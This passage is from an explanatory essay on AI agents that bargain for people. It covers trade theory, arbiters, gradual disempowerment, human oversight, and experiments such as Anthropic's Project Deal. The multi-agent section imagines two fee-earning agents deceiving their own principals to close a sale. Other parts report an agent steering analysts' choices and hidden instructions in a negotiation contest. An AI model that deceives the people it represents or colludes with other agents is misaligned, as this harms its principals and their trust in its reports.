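A price fixed from outside would also remove the reason to bluff. At a fixed $500, any buyer willing to pay more would trade with any seller willing to accept less, capturing 75 per cent of the possible surplus in the example above. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that fixed prices work poorly for bundles. If the parties trade M kinds of goods, no truthful procedure can guarantee more than 1/M of the best possible gain. For a trip that combines a flight, a hotel and a hired car, it could guarantee no more than a third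 of that gain.

### Agents that can prove their limits

The difficulty would disappear if neither side's limit were secret. As *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) notes, anyone who knew both limits could set a price at which the parties trade exactly when they should. Agents that could prove their limits to each other might come close to that result.

*Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) studies a buyer and a seller who can exchange evidence the other side can check. With the best possible exchange, they either reach an efficient outcome after a finite number of rounds or keep getting closer to one the longer they talk. People would tire of a very long exchange, but agents might complete one in seconds.

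A buyer's agent cannot easily prove the most its buyer will pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent could show that it has enough money for a $955 trip without disclosing its total budget. But this would not show how much the buyer is willing to pay, since someone with $20,000 in the bank may still refuse to spend more than $960 on the trip.

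A signed mandate has a similar weakness. Suppose Ben would pay $300 for Anna's bicycle but signs an instruction that his agent may pay no more than $230. Anna's agent can check the signature, but the document shows only what Ben has authorized. If he cannot change it, it works as a commitment device, and Anna could sign an instruction that her agent must get at least $290.

Some limits do leave evidence. A buyer with a rival offer of $940 for the same trip has no reason to pay more, and a wholesaler's invoices show much of what a product cost. Parties usually disclose such evidence only when it helps them. Agents that can prove their limits can avoid the theorem's result, but the proof has to cover what the principal wants, which often only the principal knows.

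### Who writes the rules

Someone has to choose the rules, and each choice favors somebody. Equal weights give the buyer of the trip $45, while weights that favor the seller give the buyer $30. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) treats who controls such rules as a political question. Cognizant has published its arbiter's code, so anyone can check the formula, but users who want a different one need either the operator's agreement or another service they can switch to.

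Rules can also leave out what people care about. If Anna's lock is worth more to Ben than to her, two agents that talk freely may discover this and add the lock to the bicycle sale. Cognizant's formula uses only price, and any change in the request requires a new deal. The company acknowledges that this leaves out quality, timing and cancellation terms. Aldridge would have agents report how much a few features matter to their users, because she doubts agents can easily produce complete rankings. Shahidi and colleagues are more optimistic about rankings.

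Mistakes in a market's rules may be hard to correct once people depend on the market. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a simulated market in which 25 agents hire one another for tasks such as coding and data analysis. A contractor is guaranteed half the agreed price, and the customer's agent inspects the work before deciding whether to pay the rest. Trade produced gains, but problems over payment persisted, and local changes to the rules sometimes had unintended effects across the market. Liu and colleagues favor testing rules before they are built into real platforms. Such tests can reveal bad rules, but real users may give their agents instructions the experimenters did not think of.

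### Operators that profit from their position

Whoever runs an arbiter sees both sides' limits and could sell that information, favor their own shop or charge high fees once everyone depends on the arbiter. Cognizant itself warns that an arbiter could become a chokepoint, and says that in a worldwide market a third party trusted by both sides would have to run it.

Blockchains, which are shared transaction records without a central owner, already process transactions in batches, much as Budish and his co-authors proposed for shares. But Aldridge explains that a "block builder" decides which transactions go into each batch and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price that follows. Batches should have made this kind of front-running impossible, but builders can still do it because they control the order of transactions.

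In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) predicts that a few powerful platforms will govern their own agents tightly, while nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that an agreement made by an authorized representative binds the person represented. By that standard, someone has authorized each agent's bargain, but nobody has authorized the prices and standard terms that thousands of bargains together produce.

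Baronchelli and his colleagues observed something similar in an experiment that rewarded language models for choosing the same name as a partner. Groups of models settled on shared names, and a group could strongly prefer one name even when no individual model did. The experiment shows that inspecting agents one at a time can miss what they do together, although a harmless naming game cannot show that agents will settle on harmful terms.

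Baronchelli proposes dividing powers among institutions, as markets do, rather than relying on a single sovereign to end disorder, as Hobbes wanted. In American share trading, for example, exchanges match orders, clearing houses settle the trades, a public agency investigates abuse and courts hear appeals. For agents, one company might run an arbiter and another audit it, while an independent body hears complaints and a regulator can order changes. Baronchelli would judge such an arrangement by whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to put it right.

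The dispute between Amazon and Meta fits his prediction fairly well, since a shopper who wants to use Muse on Amazon has no obvious place to appeal. But courts can sometimes intervene, as the Ninth Circuit did nine months after Amazon sued Perplexity. Dividing powers among institutions could produce faster remedies, but each could also leave difficult cases to the others. The platforms would also have to accept decisions that go against them.

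### Deals outside the market

A designed market has little control over agents that can trade somewhere else. If the buyer who would pay up to $475 and the seller with a cost of $300 fail to agree in the auction, they could still gain $175 between them by trading, and their agents could make the deal by email. If the agents expect this, they have less to lose by bluffing in the auction, so the auction works less well.

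Designed markets may also depend on undesigned ones. Aldridge reports that European regulators found that 99.9 per cent of orders in Europe's periodic share auctions used reference prices set elsewhere. An arbiter that relies on catalogue prices may have the same problem, because a seller who knows how the formula works can raise the catalogue price.

Governments could make trading with unregistered agents illegal, an option Tomašev and colleagues discuss. Regulators could also revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. But registration costs would burden a small developer more than Google or Amazon, and agents based abroad would be harder to reach. A ban on outside trading would also make a bad operator more powerful, because its users could no longer leave.

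The alternative is to make the designed market attractive enough that people choose it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that secure, auditable transactions may be the main reason to use such a market. That should appeal to a buyer who fears fraud, but two sellers who want to illegally collude to keep prices high would rather deal where nobody keeps a record.

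## The case for keeping people in the decisions

A designed market can keep records and enforce its rules, but somebody still has to notice when lawful trades together produce a bad result. The most cautious critics of AI agents would therefore keep a person involved in every important decision. They have four reasons, and someone can accept one without the rest.

### What contests reveal

Supporters of forecast-based settlement treat a contest as a wasteful way to reach a result that the rivals could have predicted. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the economist Friedrich Hayek remarked that it would be absurd to hold a sporting event, an examination or a competition for a government contract if we knew the winner in advance. Firms compete because nobody yet knows who can make a product most cheaply, or even which products people want.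 Competition reveals these facts, many of which would otherwise stay hidden.

Accurate forecasts depend on some disputes being fought out. An arbiter that predicts the outcomes of lawsuits learns from earlier verdicts. If everyone settles, it gets no new verdicts, and the old ones become a worse guide as laws, judges and products change. Suppose it estimates a company's chance of winning from the share of similar companies that won, and the true chance is 50 per cent. The standard error of its estimate is 2.5 percentage points with 400 recent verdicts, 5 points with 100, and 10 points with 25. The two companies in the contract dispute could tolerate an error of only 5 points once fighting became cheap.

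Courts could keep the forecasts accurate by trying a random sample of disputes. If 100 of every 1,000 disputes went to trial, and each trial cost the two companies $40,000 in total, a levy of $2,000 on every company in a dispute would pay for them. That is a tenth of what each company would spend on its own trial. The sample has to be random because the disputes that would otherwise reach court, those where the two sides disagree about the odds, are unlikely to be typical. Some companies would therefore have to go to trial when they would rather settle.

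Contests also produce work that benefits people other than the contestants. Suppose a city offers $1 million for the best footbridge design, and two architects, A and B, would each spend $200,000 on an entry. Their agents forecast that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The agents agree that A will submit a rough sketch, B will submit nothing, and A will give B $400,000 of the prize. Each architect saves about $200,000, and the city pays $1 million for a sketch. Such an agreement would be sensible between two heirs, but here it is collusion, because the city wanted the work that the architects avoided.

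People also value some contests for their own sake. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but people still play it and watch others play.

Hayek's argument is a reason to keep contests going, but it gives little reason to keep agents out of them. Witt (2013) reappraises Hayek in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* and describes two benefits that free-market thinkers claim for competition: it uses knowledge scattered throughout society, and it creates new knowledge through innovation. Agents that compare thousands of prices could help use scattered knowledge. A forecast is a poor substitute for innovation, because past results contain no data on a product nobody has invented yet.

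Hayek also conceded that nobody can measure how well competition works where it is most useful, because that would require already knowing the facts it is supposed to uncover. He relied instead on the long-run record of societies that use it. For the same reason, neither his critics nor his followers can calculate how much a particular settlement would lose. His argument is most persuasive for research, product design and public contracts, where outsiders use what the contestants produce. It is much weaker for a lawsuit over a painting, although a verdict can still clarify the law for other families.

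### Wants that people discover while bargaining

An agent needs instructions before it starts, but people sometimes work out what they want during a negotiation. Suppose Maya tells her agent to find her a job that pays at least $70,000. One employer offers $62,000 for a four-day week. Maya has never considered working four days, but if she had talked to the employer herself, she would have realized that the free day is worth $12,000 a year to her. Her agent rejects the offer and accepts another at $71,000. The agent has followed her instructions, but she is $3,000 a year worse off and may never find out.

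Some wants are hard to put into a mandate. If the two heirs are sisters, one may discover halfway through an argument that she cares less about the painting than about hearing that she took good care of their mother. Two agents could divide the painting's value perfectly without settling the sisters' quarrel.

Hayek made a related point about skills. He thought that people could not give a government agency a full list of what they can do, because much of their knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities. They can use that ability only once the market shows them what other people want and how urgently. This supports the argument about wants only by analogy.

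Supporters of agents reply that people already delegate negotiations to lawyers and brokers. A good lawyer calls the client when an unexpected offer arrives, and an AI agent can do the same. Maya's agent could also have asked her at the start to choose between a few imaginary job offers, which might have revealed how much she values free time. And a wish that appears during bargaining is not always more genuine than an earlier one. A shopper who wanted a $300 bicycle and buys a $900 one may have learned something about bicycles or been persuaded by a salesperson.

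*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not treat deferring to an AI as a loss of power in itself. It considers, among other things, whether deferring leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. By that standard, Maya's problem is that she doesn't know about the four-day offer, and a short summary of rejected offers would fix it.

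The comparison with lawyers is weaker for deciding what to ask. A lawyer who knows that Maya has small children might guess that a shorter week would interest her. An agent has to make similar guesses from whatever it knows about her, and if it calls her about every surprise, it saves her little time. It could instead only advise her and leave the bargaining to her. Researchers have compared this arrangement with full delegation in experiments.

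### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. As AI takes over that work, this second influence shrinks, even if nobody's legal rights change.

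A hypothetical factory earns $1 million a day and employs 1,000 people from the surrounding town. The workers want its owners to install filters that would cost $5 million. If half of them strike and output falls by half, a 20-day strike costs the owners $10 million, so installing the filters is cheaper. If machines and agents did nine-tenths of the work, a strike by half the remaining staff would cost only $50,000 a day, or $1 million over 20 days. The workers would still have the right to strike, but the owners could refuse to install the filters because sitting out the strike would be cheaper.

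Governments may respond to similar incentives. In an interview that Wilbin summarized, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" and argued that it arose because states needed free and educated citizens to compete economically and militarily. A state that could get its revenue and defence from machines would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content.

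Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Owners who no longer depend on workers can spend more of their profits on influencing politics and the media, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could become practically irreversible.

If agents bargained with each other, institutions would have to deal with people less often in everyday matters. Today a landlord who wants to raise the rent must persuade tenants, some of whom will complain, organize or talk to a newspaper. If agents on both sides settle each lease separately, the landlord may never face an angry meeting. But the tenants' agents could organize a rent strike faster than the tenants could. Which effect is larger would depend on whether tenants can instruct their agents to act together and whether the landlord still needs those particular tenants.

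*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* too readily assumes that handing decisions to AI is bad. It says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that shared their goals might serve them better and even increase their effective control. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that such risks are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

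*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points to politics as the remedy, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence.

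In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people might organize against it. In the factory example, the town could vote for a pollution law long before the last workers left. This does not entirely reassure Jedlička, who expects that the anticipation of advanced AI alone could provoke serious social conflict.

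People can wait and respond later only if they keep the ability to judge what is happening. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions lose some of that ability each time they bypass people, until voters still have formal authority but nobody has the expertise to contest a decision. A town that let agents negotiate its contracts for twenty years might have no official left who could tell a good contract from a bad one. The argument concerns a distant future, and no one has observed the whole process. Companies still depend on human customers for nearly everything they sell online.

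Competition is the step in the argument that people can examine soonest. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't. Duvenaud makes a similar point about individuals, arguing that even an agent perfectly loyal to its user can't protect them from a race in which everyone gives up a little more control to keep up. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face fully autonomous agents, which would leave some time to see how strong the pressure is. Kulveit and colleagues do not conclude that people should refuse to use agents, and the remedies they discuss include AI delegates that would speak for people and keep up with the faster pace.

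### Agents that coordinate at someone's expense

An agent that serves its principal well can still contribute to a bad result when it interacts with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides such failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
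| **Miscoordination** | The same result | They choose incompatible ways of reaching it |
| **Conflict** | Different results, though all could gain from cooperating | They miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none |
| **Collusion** | Often to avoid competing with each other | They cooperate where other people need them to compete |

Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination by training one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then having both make way for an emergency vehicle. The first had learned to pull over to the right and the second to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Agents that communicate well should avoid many such failures.

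Making AI agents more capable may not reduce conflict or collusion between them, and can make both worse. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. The user benefits, but if many assistants do this, restaurants are left with empty tables that other diners couldn't book. Each assistant is doing what its user wants, so making it more loyal or more capable would not solve the problem.

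Agents can also cooperate against the people they represent. Suppose Anna's agent is selling her bicycle to Ben's agent, and both agents earn their provider a fee for each completed sale. Ben would pay at most $200 and Anna wants at least $220, so they shouldn't make a deal. But the agents can still earn the fee if Ben's agent persuades him that such bicycles usually cost $250 and Anna's agent tells her that nobody else is interested, and neither Anna nor Ben sees the other's conversation.

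Testing agents one at a time may miss risks that appear only in groups. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of agents can lack the safety properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. He also describes a trade-off in training. Agents that learn to work together may do so when nobody wants them to, while those that learn to resist exploitation may become more aggressive. People who want agents to settle disputes therefore cannot simply ask developers to make them as cooperative as possible.

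Human representatives collude too, and cartels existed long before computers. Agents' messages may even be easier to record and inspect than a private conversation. Human review also does little for outsiders when the reviewer gains from the collusion. If two shops' agents arrive at high prices, the managers who review those prices have an incentive to approve them. Human review protects Anna and Ben better than it protects the shops' customers, who must rely on competition law or on someone else who can see both shops' prices. Experiments with pricing agents can show how often such coordination arises.

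### When approval becomes a formality

A person with the power to refuse may not use it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that its operators had one minute to override the system but decided to trust it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgment.

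The habit of approving an agent's proposals without checking them can grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gradually becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. Because the system's own answers affect how quickly this happens, a safety check before launch can't determine how much power it will have later. After an agent has proposed 200 good deals in a row, its user may approve the next one without reading it. A provider could watch for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal, counting how many users approve it, and cancelling it before it takes effect.

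Careful approval is slow. If a flat goes to the first suitable applicant and Maya's agent has to wait six hours for her to finish work, an applicant whose agent can sign immediately will get it. All the applicants might prefer that everyone read the lease first, but each gains by letting their agent sign without waiting for them, as in the heirs' prisoner's dilemma. A rule that gave every applicant 24 hours to decide would remove the advantage of signing without reading, but it would also leave the flat empty for another day.

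Companies face the same problem across borders, where a common rule is harder to impose. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as a stopgap, partly because it makes the firms and countries that adopt it less competitive. This disadvantage grows as agents improve, since each hour of human review then holds up more work.

### Thresholds, withdrawal and reserved decisions

Most decisions deserve less scrutiny than a missile launch. One compromise is to let agents settle small matters alone and require human approval above a threshold, as Walmart plans to do with its customers' purchases.

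A rough calculation shows how expensive an agent's purchase might have to be before it is worth checking. Suppose a shopper needs two minutes to check a purchase and values that time at $1. The agent gets 2 per cent of purchases wrong, a mistake wastes half the price, and a careful check catches three mistakes in four. Checking then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75 per cent of the price on average, so it is worth doing only above about $133. If 43 per cent of purchases went wrong, as in Visa's test of shopping agents, the threshold would fall to about $6. If only 2 per cent went wrong but the shopper was distracted and caught one mistake in ten, it would rise to $1,000.

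Thresholds are easy to exploit. A seller who knows that purchases under $100 need no approval can charge $99 for something worth $80, or split a $600 order into seven payments. A weekly limit would stop the splitting but not the $99 price. Money is also a poor measure of some risks, since a free app can obtain a user's medical records. And a threshold applied to each deal separately won't flag a pattern, such as a hundred small contracts that together make it hard to leave a supplier.

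A right to withdraw lets the agent close the deal and gives its principal a few days to cancel. This avoids a delay before signing but leaves the other side unsure whether the deal will hold. Suppose one buyer in ten cancels the Santa Cruz trip, half of the cancelled trips go unsold, and each unsold trip costs the seller $400. Cancellations then add an average of $20 to the seller's cost per booking. The seller raises the floor from $910 to $930 and the arbiter's price rises from $955 to $965, so customers who never cancel help pay for those who do. Trips that would have created less than $20 of surplus no longer sell.

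A right to withdraw also doesn't help people who don't notice that they got a bad deal, and some settlements wouldn't work if people could withdraw at any time. A lottery between rivals, for example, settles nothing if the loser can cancel it afterwards, so the right would have to expire before either side learned the result. People could still reconsider the lottery before then. An appeal after the result is a separate safeguard, and it usually requires stronger grounds than a change of mind.

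Some decisions could stay with people regardless of the drawbacks, and voting is an obvious example. An agent that knew its user well could fill in their ballot, and more people's preferences might then be counted. But candidates would have less reason to persuade voters in person, and whoever controlled a popular agent could influence millions of ballots at once. Reserving votes for people means accepting that some will be too busy to take part or will know little about the choices. It would also rule out Krier's idea of agents voting on community values, unless each resident confirmed their agent's vote.

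Child custody is another candidate for keeping people involved, because parents may discover what they can accept only by hearing each other, and the child has interests that neither parent's agent represents. This would make the process slower and more expensive for families who may already be short of money. Agents could still gather documents and suggest schedules, but a judge with too many cases might simply sign whatever the agents prepared.

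The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for the use of force, where the drawbacks are perhaps also greatest. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, an automated system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders could no longer order it. The threat was believable because little could stop the launch once the system had triggered it, but this also meant a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Members of the US Congress introduced legislation in 2023 to require human oversight of nuclear decisions. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar protection in other high-stakes settings, but also note that some commitments are credible only if no person can intervene. A government that keeps the power to call off its own attack therefore loses some of its ability to deter attacks by others, and it may have less time to respond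 than a rival that has automated the decision.

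## Whether agents serve the people they represent, and serve them equally

Advocates of free bargaining expect people to gain from agents that negotiate without asking them about each deal. The most cautious critics want a person to check important deals, because an agent may misunderstand what its principal wants or bargain badly without the principal noticing. Researchers have begun to test both groups' claims about how well agents do their job.

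They also disagree about equality. Tomašev and colleagues list worsening inequality as one of the main risks of an agent economy. Shahidi and colleagues make the Coasean prediction that easier bargaining will bring more worthwhile deals, but they say the results for users will depend partly on how capable their agents are. Krier expects users to switch from bad agents to better ones, but they can do so only if they notice the difference.

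### A week of trading between colleagues

The closest thing to a real test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and could not consult anyone once trading began.

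Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one run was real, and it was one of the all-Opus runs. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They answered a survey before learning which run was real or how the runs differed.

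Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare how the same people and the same items fared with each. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
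| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 1.1% |
| Price when Opus sells, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when Opus buys, all four runs | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

These sums are small, but the median item sold for only $12 and the average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the average price to a buyer or a seller. Some gaps were much wider. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35.

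A participant with three sales and three purchases, about the average, would gain around $15 from the better prices, mostly at colleagues' expense. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, sellers would push prices up by $2.68 and buyers would push them down by $2.45, leaving prices 23 cents higher. A better agent is like the extra legal work in the heirs' lawsuit, which benefits either heir individually but does little for the two together.

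The extra deals could be a real gain, since each sale presumably suits both parties. But Opus users may instead have reached buyers whom Haiku users would otherwise have found. The four runs produced 782 deals, with 186 in the all-Opus run that counted and an average of 199 in the three practice runs, two of which included Haiku. Four runs are far too few to settle the matter, but these totals give no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals.

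The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and were dealing with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic paid for their budgets and did not try to make the market adversarial. If tricks like the hidden instructions in the MIT negotiation competition work better on weaker models, the gap between stronger and weaker models could be wider among strangers than among colleagues. The gap could also be narrower than the estimates from all four runs, because those cover only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that Opus may have looked for better opportunities instead of bargaining better over the same ones.

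### Losing without noticing

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so that 4 meant fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. On a seven-point scale, people were about a fifth of a point more satisfied with deals Opus had made for them than with deals Haiku had made, but chance could easily produce that difference.

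Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. Chance would have been an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the comparison could have missed a moderate preference.

The survey showed these people the results of all four runs, an advantage ordinary users lack. Someone whose only agent sells a bicycle for $38 never learns that another agent would have sold it for $65.

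A less worrying explanation is that a person who badly wanted a snowboard may care far more about getting it than about paying $3 too much, and would then be right not to mind. Anthropic did not design the experiment to tell the two explanations apart. Both are a problem for Krier's argument, because users who do not notice a loss, or do not mind it each time, have no reason to switch, and small losses can add up over hundreds of purchases.

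People with a weaker model may not be able to make up for it by telling their agent to bargain harder. Some participants asked their agent to be nice to their colleagues, while others told it to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, the remaining difference was within the range of chance. Aggressive sellers' items were no more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid no less.

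The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part for the whole market. These instructions did not seem to affect prices much. The test is rough, because Claude classified participants as aggressive or not by reading their interviews, and all of them were bargaining over household items. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

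If instructions really matter less than the model, people who find them hard to write don't need to be good at it. But people who can only afford a weak model then can't make up for it with careful instructions.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

When participants in the Anthropic market exchanged their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but did not know about the first snowboard, which he would never have overlooked himself.

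Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this kind of failure more closely. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. Their agents then negotiated trades with one another so that everyone would take home a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check whether their agent would rank them the same way.

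Agent and person agreed on 61 per cent of pairs of books, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs among ten books. Random guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good after such a short chat, which is fair, but it is much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A rough calculation shows how this can cost a buyer more than poor haggling. If a novel is worth $15 to Maya and a biography is worth $5, an agent that picks the wrong one 39 per cent of the time costs her 0.39 × $10 = $3.90 on average. That is more than the $2.45 that the stronger model saved buyers in the earlier experiment.

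The real loss is probably smaller, because agents should make most of their mistakes between books that a person likes about equally. But a swap involves two people, and misreading either person's preferences can spoil it. Options also differ more in value when the choice is more important. An agent might negotiate an extra $2,000 a year from an employer, but the overlooked four-day week was worth $12,000 a year to Maya.

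Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This supports the earlier result but isn't independent evidence, because the same company tested its own models on its own employees. A stronger model solves only part of the problem if it lacks information about the person it represents. A longer interview would help, as would access to old purchases and messages, but people may not want to share those records.

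AI models fill in the preferences that a user leaves out. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* tested this in October 2026 by searching e-commerce company Shopify's catalog for "coffee beans", saving the first 20 products and having each of three Claude models pick one to buy in 50 separate trials. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 usually picked the most-reviewed dark roast. Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times, on the grounds that it was the safest choice for someone who had stated no preferences. Across six such searches, the three models never all agreed.

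This is one person's informal test, and it deliberately withheld the budget, taste and purchase history that a good agent would use. A request for coffee beans also has no right answer. Still, a shopper who types two words gets a choice that depends on which model runs the agent, and probably assumes it was made to suit them. A seller could win or lose nearly all the vague requests that go through a popular model.

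### Taking advice or handing over

Maya could bargain for herself and use an agent only as an adviser. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared this with full delegation. Its 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had colored chips and a private value for each color. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players kept whatever value they had gained.

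In each game, all players had access to the same one of three kinds of help: an adviser that suggested a trade before the player acted, a coach that commented on a trade the player had drafted, or a delegate that made the move for the player. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with added instructions that had let it outperform people in games where every player was an agent. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help or act alone.

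The adviser was the version 44 per cent of people liked best, and 19 per cent preferred the delegate, but only access to the delegate raised a group's total gain by a statistically significant amount. In all three versions, the model's proposals created more joint value than people's own. But players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored those proposals and went back to the cautious trades people make on their own.

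Delegates also raised the gains of players who did not use one, by 21.6 per cent. A trade goes through only if someone else wants it, so a player who proposes better trades improves the choices of the other two. The benefit to the delegate's own user is less certain. Zhu and colleagues estimate it at about one and a half times the average gain among everyone offered the delegate, including those who did not use it, but they call this estimate suggestive.

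This is the best evidence here for free bargaining, because it compares the two arrangements directly and people's caution made them worse off. But the game assigned each player an exact value for every chip, so the delegate faced none of the uncertainty that held back the book trade. Nor could any player discover partway through that they wanted something else. Trades also increased the total to be shared, unlike a fight over a fixed prize. Delegation looks most promising where people can put numbers on what they want, as a company buying steel usually can but the two sisters with their mother's painting cannot.

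Few other experiments are relevant to this question. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of people working with AI, and only a handful of those studies involved handing over the decision in a structured way. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a short time to veto what a delegate has done, which is one of several approval designs meant to combine speed with control.

Advice from agents is also riskier than it seems. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an experiment that Anthropic published on 27 October 2026. Fifty specialists in data analysis used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory program. They made four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.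 A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone. The analysts made the choice it pushed them toward in 86% of cases.

The analysts chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, when about 50 per cent would be expected without its influence. When the agent disagreed with a view an analyst had already expressed, the analyst gave way 60 per cent of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned where they had got them.

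The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary agent would probably sway people less. Analysts who worked with AI were also faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Still, it is odd that the chip traders resisted good advice while the analysts accepted advice chosen by a coin flip. Perhaps this is because the traders knew what each chip was worth to them and had their own idea of a good trade, whereas the analysts had no correct answer to compare with. Choosing between job offers is more like the analysts' task. An adviser that talks Maya into one of two jobs has done much of what a delegate would do, but she believes she made the decision herself.

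### Good bargainers that nobody hires

An agent can know exactly what its principal wants and bargain skilfully, yet still get nothing if it ignores its rivals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers need goods moved and carriers own the trucks. Each side had nine kinds of negotiating program, all active at the same time, and every shipper's program bargained over price with every carrier's.

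Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure then matched shippers with carriers. Shippers ranked the carriers they had agreed on a price with from lowest price to highest, and carriers ranked shippers from highest to lowest. A carrier that had agreed on a price with a shipper could therefore still lose the job to a cheaper carrier.

One program had learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It had practised negotiating with one opponent at a time and earned a higher reward for closing at a better price. No rival could take a deal away from it in training, so it learned to hold out for a good price and never learned that it could lose the job by doing so.

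Suppose a route usually costs $1,600 and this program gets a shipper to agree to $1,700. If the shipper has also agreed to $1,560 with another carrier, it picks that one. With nine carriers and nine shippers, some other shipper may still be free. With only seven shippers, at least two carriers get no job, and the expensive ones lose out first. The table shows the results for four of the nine carrier programs. The margin is the price minus the route's usual price, averaged over all negotiations, with those that don't lead to a job counted as zero.

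| Carrier's program | Jobs won, nine shippers | Jobs won, seven shippers | Margin, nine shippers | Margin, seven shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
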